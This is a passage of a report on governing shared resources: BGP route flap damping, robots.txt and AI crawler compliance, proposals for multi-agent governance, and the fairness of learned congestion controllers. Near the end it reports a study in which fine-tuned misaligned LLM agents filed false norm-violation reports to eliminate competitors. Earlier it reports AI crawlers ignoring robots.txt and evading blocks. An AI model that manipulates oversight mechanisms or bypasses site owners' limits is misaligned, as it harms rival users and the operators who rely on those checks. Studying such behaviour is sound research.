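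### Ostrom's conditions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that people can share a resource without an owner and not ruin it, contrary to what economists had long expected. She compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations with others that had failed, and identified eight conditions common to the lasting ones. The table applies these conditions to TCP's congestion rules and to the American ride-through standards for solar and wind plants.

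| Ostrom's condition | TCP congestion control | American ride-through standards |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | No, anyone online can send | Yes, only connected plants |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Partly, since Reno's rule wastes fast, long paths | Partly, with exemptions for old plants |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Yes, the IETF is open to anyone | Yes for companies, which vote on drafts |
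| Monitors who are users or answer to them | No, only researchers' occasional measurements | Partly, through audits and new recorders |
| Penalties that start small and increase | No | Yes, leniency at first and then possible fines |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly, through discussion that binds nobody | Partly, through comments and a slow federal process |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | Yes | Yes, subject to federal approval |
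| Layers of organisation for large systems | Partly, as each network manages its own queues | Yes, regional bodies work under NERC |

TCP's rules fail on limits, monitoring and penalties, yet they have lasted since the late 1980s. One explanation is that, although TCP has billions of users, a few operating system makers and large online services choose the algorithms. They know one another, attend the same meetings and would suffer from a congested internet themselves. On this view, TCP is more like Ostrom's villages than the table suggests, although Google's early deployment of BBR shows how freely one of them can act.

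The ride-through standards meet more of the conditions, but large losses of solar output continued for years after the Blue Cut fire, while auditors checked documents rather than the plants' behaviour. A plant owner cannot see another plant's trip settings the way an irrigator can see whether a neighbour is taking too much water. Monitoring seems to matter most here, and technology makes it the hardest condition to meet.

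### Route flap damping, a norm that operators reversed

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, they can reach and by what path. In the early 1990s, a single faulty line could make a prefix repeatedly disappear and reappear, which is called flapping. Every core router had to process each change, and some crashed under the load.

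Route flap damping, developed in 1993, makes a router ignore a route that changes too often. The router adds a penalty for each change and lets the total decay over time. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) describes the aim as reducing load and preventing lasting oscillations without delaying routes that are generally stable.

The two main router makers, Cisco and Juniper, chose different defaults.

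| Setting | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty when a route is withdrawn | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty when it is announced again | 0 | 1,000 |
| Penalty when its path changes | 500 | 500 |
| Router suppresses the route above | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Router uses it again below | 750 | 750 |
| Time for the penalty to halve | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

A penalty of 2,500 therefore takes 15 × log₂(2,500/750), or about 26 minutes, to fall to 750. Nobody can use the route through that router in the meantime.

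Different settings made faults hard to trace, because traffic could arrive by a path whose routers damped less. RIPE, the forum of European network operators, responded with common settings. Barber, Doran and colleagues (1998), in *RIPE Routing-WG Recommendation for coordinated route-flap damping parameters*, wanted all internet providers to apply them and router makers to adopt them as defaults. The makers did not adopt them. According to AfNOG's *Route Flap Damping History*, a slide from an African operators' workshop, many providers switched on the makers' own values "without thinking".

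### The finding of 2002

Operators credited route flap damping with much of the internet's stability, although nobody had measured its effect rigorously. Mao, Govindan and colleagues showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that damping could cut off a route that had failed only once.

In the example, five routers are all connected to one another, and an outside router X reaches them through router 5. Router 1 provides the route to a destination and withdraws it once. At first, the other routers still have paths to the destination that they received from each other, so they try those paths, which no longer work. Router 5 sends X an update for each path it tries.

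| What router 5 tells X | Cisco total | Juniper total |
|---|---|---|
| Path through 2 and 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Path through 2, 3 and 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Path through 3, 4, 2 and 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Route withdrawn | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Route announced again | 2,500 | 3,500 |

The totals leave out a small amount of decay, but both end above the limit, so X ignores a working route after a single failure. RIPE's settings did not prevent this, because suppression began at the fourth flap and X had counted four before the route returned. Under those settings, X could ignore the route for up to an hour.

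Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect on Cisco and Juniper routers in a four-router laboratory network. In their simulations, it depended on the network's layout, and more alternative paths did not always make it more likely. They proposed that routers ignore the steady run of changes that typically follows a single failure.

Route-flap damping counted the repeated updates from one event as many separate events. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006) cited a measurement in which a single route withdrawal produced 41 BGP events a few networks away. Differences in routers' timers and processor speeds contributed by making updates about the withdrawal arrive at different times along different paths. A test of one router with one neighbour would not have shown this problem.

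### From withdrawal to new settings

The people responsible for the norm accepted the finding quickly. Panigl (2002) thanked the researchers in *Route Flap Damping*, a September message to RIPE's routing group, and proposed that the group support their conclusion. He had helped write the recommendations, which had described the effect, though less clearly, since 1998, and he had seen severe cases that July. Tony Barber, another original author, replied that damping still seemed better than leaving constantly oscillating routes alone, and asked for more data.

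Even so, RIPE did not withdraw the recommendation until May 2006. By then routers were powerful enough that flapping was no longer a major concern, and no router maker had adopted the proposed fix. Smith and Panigl wrote that "the cure has become worse than the disease" and advised providers not to use damping.

A year later Randy Bush, an engineer who had publicised the 2002 finding, was still urging operators to turn it off because it hurt their own customers and other people's. On the same operators' mailing list, ytti (2007) replied that the idea was good but the implementation was bad. A router could rank an unstable route below its stable alternatives, so traffic would still have a path when there was no alternative.

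Turning damping off also had a drawback, because a few prefixes kept flapping. In *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping*, Bush, Pelsser and colleagues (2013) reported that 3 per cent of prefixes caused 36 per cent of BGP updates, and compared different limits using data from an operating network.

| Limit for suppression | Prefixes suppressed at some point | Reduction in updates |
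|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11.26% |
| 18,000 | 0.32% | 8.12% |

Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 spared about six in seven of the prefixes that had been suppressed and kept two-fifths of the benefit. RIPE then advised operators to set the limit to at least 6,000. It also asked router makers to let operators set it as high as 50,000, because the worst prefixes flap far more than it takes to reach 6,000.

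*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) brought revised damping settings into an IETF standard. It noted that the old settings had severely penalised sites for being well connected, which careful sites pay for, and that many operators had turned damping off. It also noted that there was still no consensus on a single set of default values.

In 2020, Caitlin Gray and colleagues announced and withdrew test routes on a schedule and used the results to infer which networks were damping them. They found that old vendor defaults were still in use, eighteen years after the finding and fourteen years after RIPE had advised against damping.

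### Changing equipment already in service

Changing a damping limit takes a few lines of configuration, so the effort involved does not explain the delay. Germany finished most of its retrofit of solar inverters, a much harder task, because the law specified who had to do the work, by when, and who would pay.

Nobody had a list of the routers whose route flap damping needed changing, so researchers had to infer it from outside the networks. RIPE could advise operators but not oblige them to act. Operators also had little to alert them to the problem, because a suppressed route looks much like a failure elsewhere and some of the harm falls on other networks' customers.

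Router makers could have reached many of these operators by changing the defaults in a software update. Bush and colleagues hesitated to recommend this because a new default "might surprise operators who use the default", some of whom might rely on the old limit to keep down the number of routes and updates their routers handle. An update would have changed networks whose operators had not asked for it, possibly all at once and with nobody watching the result. The old default was doing known harm, so a staged and well-publicised change would probably have been less risky than keeping it, but somebody would have had to take responsibility for the change.

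## Rules for web crawlers and AI agents

A website is a shared resource for the programs that request its pages. In 1994, crawlers (programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find) overwhelmed a site run by Martijn Koster. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, he came up with robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Search engines adopted it, and it served as an unofficial standard until the IETF published a formal version in 2022.

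### What robots.txt can express

*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) defines a file made up of groups of rules. Each group names one or more crawlers, and each rule allows or disallows addresses that start with a given path. If several rules match an address, the longest one applies, so a site can disallow "/archive/" but still allow "/archive/index.html". Crawlers not named in the file follow the group marked with an asterisk, if there is one.

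Crawlers choose their own names, and Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

The standard does not limit how fast a crawler requests pages. Many sites add a crawl-delay line, which *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes as the minimum number of seconds between a bot's requests. The standard does not define this line, and crawlers may ignore it. The delay also applies to each crawler separately, so total traffic can still grow with the number of crawlers, a weakness it shares with a cap on each controller's gain. With a delay of 30 seconds, one crawler can fetch 2,880 pages a day, and 130 crawlers can fetch 374,400.

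Robots.txt is also a slow way to signal overload. A crawler may reuse its copy of the file for 24 hours, so a site's new rules may take a day to reach every crawler.

The standard has one rule that resembles backing off, but it covers only the request for robots.txt itself. If the server responds with an error code from 500 to 599, which indicates a server failure, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the code is from 400 to 499, the crawler may fetch everything. That range includes 429, the code for "too many requests", so the standard, read literally, lets a crawler fetch the whole site even after the server has told it to slow down.

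Servers can also send a Retry-After message, which *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes as a way of asking clients to back off. It works much faster than robots.txt, but it also relies on clients to comply.

### How often crawlers comply

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at Duke University over 40 days in early 2025, including some from 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, the researchers used three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each.

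Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers scored 0.895 out of 1 when robots.txt specified a 30-second delay, but only 0.348 when it disallowed the whole site. The first score probably overstates their compliance, because these crawlers rarely checked robots.txt, and a bot that visits once a minute meets a 30-second delay without reading the file.

Bots that serve the search-marketing industry complied best, and ordinary search engine crawlers were among the worst. Some apparent violations may have come from impostors using a compliant crawler's name. An earlier study of seven AI crawlers found that six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The exception was ByteDance's crawler, whose operator had made no such promise.

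Commercial measurements suggest that compliance is getting worse. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13 per cent of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. Digiday reports that the share was 30 per cent by the fourth quarter. PPC Land reports that, in Europe, ChatGPT's page fetcher and two other bots each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the sites that had explicitly disallowed them.

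These figures need caution because TollBit sells a paywall for bots and counts every request to a disallowed page as a violation, whatever the operator says its bot is for. The share can also rise when the bots' behaviour hasn't changed. A crawler that ignores robots.txt and visits 100 sites commits violations on 13 if 13 disallow it, and on 30 if 30 do. Site owners have been adding restrictions. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7 per cent of sites disallowed AI crawlers by name and a further 27.2 per cent disallowed all bots.

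### Fetching a page for a user

AI companies' bots once mostly gathered text for training models, but they increasingly fetch pages to answer users' questions. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that training crawls fell by about 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by bots that retrieve pages for answers rose by about 33 per cent. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports that fetches triggered by users' questions grew more than 15-fold over 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites.

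It is unclear whether robots.txt applies to these visits, and AI companies disagree about it. The fetchers of OpenAI and xAI do not honour the file. An assistant opening a page at a user's request is arguably closer to a browser than to a crawler working through a whole site, but *Fetch, Read, Reuse* argues that the fetcher differs from a browser because it passes the page to software instead of showing it to a person.

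The load on a server does not depend on the purpose of a visit. If an assistant opens ten pages to answer a question that a person would have answered by reading one, the load is ten times as high, and the site may get no reader in return.

### Overload and how sites respond

Kim and colleagues cite accounts of sites that went offline after thousands of download requests from scrapers associated with AI companies. But visit counts can be misleading, because a crawler that makes fewer visits can download more data. In their data, Apple's crawler made about 118,000 visits and downloaded 0.21 gigabytes, while ChatGPT's page fetcher made about 3,000 visits and downloaded 0.98 gigabytes.

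The load a crawler puts on a site also depends on which pages it requests. Large sites keep copies of popular pages in caches close to their readers. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, reports that AI crawlers tend to request rarely read pages, which the caches do not hold, so its main data centres have to supply them. Suppose readers request 1,000 pages and the caches supply 950, while crawlers request 100 and the caches supply 20. The crawlers then make 9 per cent of all requests but 62 per cent of those that reach the main data centres.

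Site owners have several defences, each with a weakness.

| Response | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking by name | The server refuses listed crawlers | A crawler can give another name |
| Blocking by address | The server refuses certain network addresses | Operators can switch addresses |
| CAPTCHA | The visitor solves a puzzle | It annoys people, and AI can now solve many puzzles |
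| Proof of work | The visitor's computer does a calculation before the page loads | The calculation costs a large company little |
| Tarpit | The server feeds the crawler endless fake pages | The server has to produce them |
| Rate limit | The server refuses requests above a set pace | A crawler can spread its requests over many addresses |
| Payment | The crawler pays for access | The site has to know who is crawling |

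Proof of work makes mass downloading require much more computing than ordinary reading. If each page requires one second of calculation, a person who reads 20 pages waits 20 seconds, while a crawler that fetches a million pages needs 11.6 days of processor time. But a company with 100 processors can finish the calculations in under three hours, so the method works best against operators with little equipment.

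Per-address rate limits have a similar gap. A limit of 60 requests a minute stops a single fast machine, but 10,000 addresses that each send one request a minute produce about 167 requests a second without breaking it. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare reported this kind of evasion in August 2025. It said Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared crawlers and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

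Blocking crawlers can also hurt the site. More than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify came from bots with several purposes, so a site that blocks a bot to prevent training may also disappear from search results. *terms.txt* proposes a protocol for consent and payment, because robots.txt cannot state a price or a permitted rate. Unlike robots.txt, a price would give crawlers a reason to fetch less, but only if the site can refuse those that do not pay.

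### Signed identity

Most of these defences would work better if a site could tell which crawler it was dealing with. A request labelled as coming from OpenAI's GPTBot may come from anyone. Web Bot Auth, which engineers are developing at the IETF, addresses this with digital signatures. The operator publishes a public key and signs its bot's requests with the matching private key, so the site can check that a request came from the holder of the private key.

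A signature lets a site recognise a badly behaved bot but does not make the bot slow down. Sites could give signed bots a higher rate limit, which would reward operators for identifying themselves, much as a sender could reward honest receivers under the ECN nonce. Operators with something to hide would leave their bots unsigned, and a site that refused all unsigned visitors would also turn away ordinary readers.

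Signatures also don't settle who vouches for the keys. Gradient Institute says AI agents have nothing comparable to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates to websites and made encrypted connections nearly universal. Identities are also difficult to withdraw, because without a central provider nobody can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are poorly suited to agents that run for months.

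Usage limits need to take identity into account because one person can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. A limit of 10 requests a minute per agent would allow a person with 88 agents 880 requests a minute. Floyd faced the same problem with browsers that opened several TCP connections, but a user can create thousands of agents.

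### Agent protocols

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan, act through software tools, look at the result and try again. Agents from different companies need common protocols to work together. The best known are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which Google started and the Linux Foundation took over in 2025. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief by Nugteren for the Quebec AI institute Mila, describes these protocols as enabling coordination between providers at scale.

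A common message format lets agents connect, but they can still misunderstand each other. Gradient Institute gives the example of a field labelled "deadline", which one company's agent may interpret differently from another's. It suggests adding an agreed vocabulary on top of the format.

Agents also have to find tools and other agents, and public registries have begun to list both. In AI Village, a long-running experiment with several leading models, the agents registered themselves on such lists and wrote files with contact instructions for other agents. Agents also increasingly write the tools. The UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the protocol) in early 2025, and in 62 per cent a year later.

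Payment companies have moved fastest on authorisation. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase.

Formats, directories and logins do not determine what an agent does when a tool is overloaded. The operator of a popular tool does not know how many agents will use it. Suppose 10,000 agents call a tool at once, and the tool answers 1,000 calls a second and rejects the rest. If every rejected agent retries exactly one second later, 9,000 calls arrive in the next second, then 8,000, and so on. The tool receives 55,000 calls to give 10,000 answers. If the agents instead spread their first retries randomly over 12 seconds, about 750 arrive each second, and the tool receives roughly 19,000 calls in all.

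TCP's exponential backoff and Wi-Fi's random draw solved similar problems, so engineers could write such a retry rule today. A conventional program stops after its last programmed retry, but an agent may then try to get the same data another way, perhaps through a different tool on the same server. Agents can also start other agents to share the work. The rule would have to count all these attempts together, or an agent could comply with it and still multiply the load on the server.

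### Four proposals

Of the main proposals for governing agents from different organisations, Gradient Institute's August 2026 report, which the Australian government commissioned, covers conduct most fully. The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, announced in September 2026, came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution in Paris. Nugteren deals with the EU's AI Act. In *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues argue for norms that agents work out among themselves.

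| Proposal | Identity and records | Testing and evaluation | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Institute | Verifiable identities, shared incident reports | Joint tests by the organisations involved | Quotas, throttling, delays, caps on each agent's rate of action |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Agent IDs, model registries, incident reports | Tests of agents interacting with other systems | Automated containment |
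| Nugteren | Identifiers, logs across providers, joint investigations | Interaction tests for high-risk systems | Left to buyers, who could specify safeguards |
| Li and colleagues | A changing network of trust between agents | Measures of fairness and stability | Penalties that change as agents interact |

### Gradient Institute's three tiers

Gradient Institute sorts systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as an operator controls its own data centre. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as brokers do on a stock exchange. Open environments have no common authority, so organisations can only restrict their own agents or adopt voluntary standards.

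A company can be in an open environment without realising it. If it builds a customer service agent for human customers and some of them send their own agents, the company is part of a system it has never tested.

The report's most direct proposals on load concern federated governance. It argues that voluntary restraint fails because an organisation whose agents spare a shared resource loses out to those whose agents do not. It therefore proposes that the shared platform enforce limits through prices, quotas or rationing, and throttle or pause activity when total use passes a threshold. In open environments, it recommends that each organisation cap its agents' rate of actions, total consumption and tool calls, but says the right thresholds are hard to determine.

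TCP is a partial counterexample to their argument about restraint, because default settings kept most senders to its rules. A few companies supply most of the leading AI models, so their defaults might do the same for agents. But the software around a model can control how often an agent acts, and anyone can write or change that software, so defaults would probably cover a smaller share of agents than of TCP senders.

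The proposal would keep the triggers for throttling secret so that agents cannot game them. But developers cannot design an agent to slow down before it reaches a limit they don't know. A published rule for slowing down, with a secret threshold as a last resort, would avoid most of this problem.

They also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on a market. In their example, many shopping agents all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which raises its price, so they all switch again. A delay gives people time to step in, but if every agent waits exactly one hour, they still all switch together, an hour later and on older information. Random delays would spread the switches out, as the different waiting times did for German inverters.

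No organisation has the authority to halt agents across several platforms, and Gradient Institute notes that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. A stock exchange, by contrast, can pause trading because every trade on it passes through its systems.

### Identity, testing and the AI Act

The Cooperative AI Foundation's closest proposal to a rule on conduct is automated containment that responds at the speed of AI systems. Its other proposals mainly concern identifying agents, testing them, reporting incidents and using liability or insurance to encourage good behaviour. Containment acts after trouble has started, like load shedding on a grid, so agents would still need rules for normal operation.

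Nugteren shows why the AI Act is poorly suited to failures between agents. Providers of high-risk systems have to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider can see only its own logs. Even with complete logs, the best AI method in a study she cites named the agent responsible for a failure only 53.5 per cent of the time and the exact step 14.2 per cent of the time.

Two of her nine recommendations are communication standards, which would cover identifiers, authentication and logging, and interaction tests where providers can foresee that agents will meet. She accepts that providers cannot test against every possible partner, so she asks for tests under competitive pressure and conflicting instructions. That is reasonable, but the tests also need a standard for judging the results. Without a rule for how agents should respond to overload, two laboratories could watch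 the same agent retry 50 times and disagree about whether it passed.

The Act's heaviest duties also leave out many agents, because they apply to high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. Nugteren suggests that the European Commission consider adding agents above some level of autonomy to the high-risk list. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked components that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, but this does not cover separately controlled agents with no common purpose. The guidelines also require an agent to disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to deal with a person. Neither provision limits how fast or how often agents act. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

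Starting with identity and logging is defensible because engineers know how to sign a request or keep a record, whereas nobody yet knows the right rate limit for an agent that books travel or compares prices. Records would also provide data for choosing such limits. The risk is that governments and companies stop there, as American grid auditors did when they checked documents rather than whether solar plants stayed connected.

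### Norms that agents learn

Li and colleagues think that predefined rules cannot keep up with independently built systems that go on learning after release. They propose norms that start as a penalty on each agent's goal:

adjusted goal = original goal − α × H

Here H measures harmful behaviour, such as hoarding a resource, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent gains 10h − h² from using h units of a resource. Without a penalty, it does best by using 5 units. If H equals h and α is 4, it does best by using 3. Five such agents use 15 units in total. If the resource can supply only 15 units and five more agents arrive, α has to rise to 7, which cuts each agent's use to 1.5 units.

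A penalty that adapts can therefore handle a growing number of agents, unlike a fixed cap. In their formula for stability, Li and colleagues assume without proof that the norm moves steadily towards an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that norms may never settle. The proposal also depends on somebody applying the penalty, and a company that can choose its agent's goals can leave the penalty out.

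A predefined rule can still adapt to conditions, so the case against such rules is weaker than it looks. TCP's congestion control rule has been public since 1988, yet each sender's speed changes with the traffic around it. The case against predefined rules uses the example of self-driving cars from different makers, which learn how closely they can follow one another and may learn something useful from a minor collision. Controllers that learned this way on a power grid could cause a blackout.

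## Experiments with norms on learned systems

Congestion control is a good test of whether a norm can govern a system that learns, because the norm is old and engineers know how to measure violations. Anyone can read a hand-written algorithm to see how a sender responds to a lost packet. Researchers have also trained neural networks to set the sending rate. A neural network's response depends on tens of thousands of numerical weights, so engineers mostly have to find it by testing.

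### How a congestion controller learns

Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called the reward and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Orca, a widely studied example, keeps CUBIC running underneath and corrects it at regular intervals. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, describe the steps:

1. A small neural network reads the connection's recent throughput, loss rate and delay, along with a few other measurements.
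2. It produces a number *a* between −1 and 1.
3. Orca multiplies CUBIC's window by 2 to the power 2*a*, so the result lies between a quarter of CUBIC's window and four times its size.
4. During training, the reward is the throughput, minus a penalty for losses, divided by the delay. Orca scales it against the best throughput and delay seen so far.

On a link where the best throughput is 100 Mbps and the best delay is 40 milliseconds, a connection running at 90 Mbps with a 40-millisecond delay scores 0.9, ignoring losses. At 100 Mbps and 80 milliseconds it scores only 0.5, so the reward discourages long queues. But the reward doesn't account for other connections' traffic. If Orca goes from 50 to 80 Mbps by pushing a CUBIC flow from 50 down to 20, and the delay stays the same, Orca's score rises by 60 per cent.

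Yang and colleagues trained their models with 256 copies running in parallel. Each copy had its own emulated link with one client and one server, so it did not train against a competitor.

Aurora, a learned congestion controller published in 2019, was trained in a simulator. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) reports that its original tests sent a single flow down a single path. Such a test shows how well a controller fills an empty link but not how it shares a link with other traffic. In an earlier study by Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, Aurora performed poorly when several flows competed with each other or with TCP, and they left it out of the 2025 study.

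### How learned controllers treat CUBIC

Mazilu and colleagues ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours. They tested three neural-network controllers: Orca; Sage, which learned from recordings of existing algorithms; and Astraea, whose reward includes fairness. They also tested Vivace, which adjusts its rate by trial and error using a human-readable formula, and the hand-written BBRv3.

In one set of tests, each controller shared a 100 Mbps link with one CUBIC flow. The researchers varied the delay and set the bottleneck buffer to 0.2, 1 or 4 times the amount of data the path itself holds.

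| Controller | Buffer 0.2 times the path | Buffer equal to the path | Buffer 4 times the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Took most of the link | Depended on which flow started first | Usually took less than CUBIC |
| Sage | Usually took more, with very variable results | Left most of the link to CUBIC | Left most of the link to CUBIC |
| Astraea | Roughly even at most delays | Gave way, almost entirely on long paths | Gave way almost entirely on all but short paths |
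| Vivace | Took less | Took less | Took less |
| BBRv3 | Took most of the link | Took most of the link | Closer to even on long paths |

A controller that takes less bandwidth than CUBIC counts as friendly by the usual definition, even if it sends almost nothing. Astraea and Sage often met the definition by taking less bandwidth, which protects existing users but gives nobody a reason to adopt them.

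The differences were larger when one flow competed with several CUBIC flows. With the smallest buffer, Orca got nearly 100 times the throughput of the average CUBIC flow, Astraea at least 10 times and Sage 1 to 100 times. BBRv3 got two to three times the average. Mazilu and colleagues describe Astraea inconsistently, calling its behaviour in the small-buffer test against one CUBIC flow both friendly and aggressive.

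Orca's behaviour depended on what it had measured earlier. With a buffer that could hold as much data as the path, it shared fairly if CUBIC was already using the link, probably because it never measured the path while it was empty and so underestimated its capacity. If Orca started first, it took nearly all the bandwidth. Tests that always started the CUBIC flow first would have missed this unfairness.

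Sage's developers had tested its friendliness with two flows at a single setting. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced that result, but it did not predict what happened at other settings. Sage had trained with two CUBIC flows, and it became more aggressive as the number of competitors grew.

Astraea was the fairest controller when its flows competed with each other within its training range of 10 to 140 milliseconds of delay and 40 to 100 Mbps. Beyond that range its fairness declined, and at 200 milliseconds the flow that started first kept far more than its share. Astraea's developers had reported extremely fair sharing, but their published configuration gave each flow its own queue. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that the separate queues produced some of the reported fairness.

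### Attempts to prove good behaviour

Testing covers only the conditions somebody thought of, so some researchers try to prove that a controller obeys a rule for every input within a range. Under the rule Yang and colleagues chose, the window must not grow if the queueing delay has stayed in the top quarter of its range, and must not shrink if the delay has stayed in the bottom quarter. Under a second rule, a 5 per cent error in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1 per cent.

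The verifier takes a range of delays and calculates a range certain to contain every window the network could choose. If the window must not grow and the calculated changes run from −6 to +2 packets, three-quarters of the range complies. The verifier adds this 0.75 to the training reward, so the network moves towards provable compliance.

With both small and large buffers, the version of Orca improved by this method could be proved to follow the whole long-queue rule in 50 to 66 per cent of time steps. That was 2.2 to 3.6 times the rate for the original Orca. For the measurement-error rule, the share of time steps rose from under 5 per cent to between 44 and 70 per cent. The improved controller's worst delays were up to 78 per cent shorter than the original's, with similar use of the link.

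The proof still failed in a third to a half of the steps. The controller did not necessarily break the rule in those steps, because the calculated range is wider than the true one. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) note in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact methods are hard to scale to larger networks.

A bigger limitation is that neither rule covers fairness to other senders. CUBIC itself would break the rule about long queues, because it keeps speeding up until the buffer overflows. A controller that obeyed the rule would therefore tend to yield bandwidth to CUBIC, as Astraea does. Proving that a controller does limited harm to CUBIC would require modeling CUBIC's reactions as well as the network's.

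### Algorithms written by language models

A language model can also write the algorithm as ordinary code. In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models*, He, Gottipati and colleagues (2025) asked four models to improve the BBR code in Microsoft's implementation of QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP. Each model produced 3,000 modifications, of which 138 to 1,663 compiled. The researchers tested the compiled versions under 408 network conditions. The best raised throughput by 27 per cent with almost no change in delay, while tuning BBR's existing settings gained less than 10 per cent.

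Most modifications made little difference and some cut performance by 20 to 80 per cent, so the gains came from generating thousands of versions and choosing the best. The score for each version was the percentage gain in throughput minus ten times the percentage rise in delay. Like Orca's reward, this score doesn't measure the effect on competing flows, so a modification that raised throughput by taking bandwidth from other flows would look like an improvement.

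People can read the winning code, unlike a neural network's weights. One winner multiplies BBR's sending gains by one minus the loss rate, so it responds to losses, but gently, cutting the gains by only 5 per cent at 5 per cent loss. Another raises the gains by a sixteenth under certain conditions and might well harm competing flows more. An IETF reviewer could spot both points before running a test, then check them by testing against CUBIC, as the 2025 guidance requires.

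*CCA Reimagined* (2026) contains an algorithm generated by a language model that closely resembles the old norm. It halves the window after heavy losses, cuts it by a quarter after light losses and by a tenth when delay rises, and adds a fixed amount when conditions are stable. It then waits two seconds. If the window can't change during the wait, shrinking it from 32 packets to one takes five halvings and at least eight seconds, whereas a standard TCP sender drops to one packet after a single timeout.

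### Agents that report each other

A congestion controller only sets a sending rate, but language-model agents can do harm in ways that are harder to measure. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) ran three 15-round simulations to test whether such agents could police each other.

- **Social media:** 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. An agent's reward is its votes. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and ban deceptive claims, among other things.
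- **Chatbots:** Agents work in pairs that answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing:** 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish and may each take up to 100 a round. The norms come from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

The fishing rules show the problem with a fixed cap per controller. The lake can replace at most 225 fish a round. Two agents that always take 100 could fish indefinitely, but three would eventually empty the lake, and twenty would empty it in their second harvest.

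Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad, and all used the same underlying model, mainly Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt made some agents bad by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They gave other bad agents prompts that told them to win at any cost, hinted that they could use the rules to eliminate rivals, or told them outright to file reports for that purpose.

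Any agent could report another for breaking a norm, and a removed agent stopped earning. Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The reported agent is out immediately |
| Checked | A small language model examines the reported agent's recent actions and removes it if it finds a violation |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter |
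| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's record, and the check takes place once their total is high enough |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's record more than the last |

The checker, Qwen3-0.6B, saw only an agent's actions, not its reasoning, much as a grid operator sees only an inverter's output. The researchers later scored the results with a larger model, gpt-5-mini, which also read the reasoning. gpt-5-mini agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents and tended to miss violations.

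### What the bad agents did with the reports

Under the naive mechanism, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports in the social media and chatbot simulations, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate a competitor. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents reported mostly real violations, perhaps because removing a greedy fisher leaves more fish for everyone else.

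In the fishing simulation, bad agents with aggressive prompts reported others so indiscriminately that most agents were removed within three rounds. The naive mechanism does not limit this damage, because an agent may report every other agent once per round. In principle, a single agent could remove all 63 of its rivals from a platform in one round.

The scores in the next table measure how well each mechanism removed violators without removing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random.

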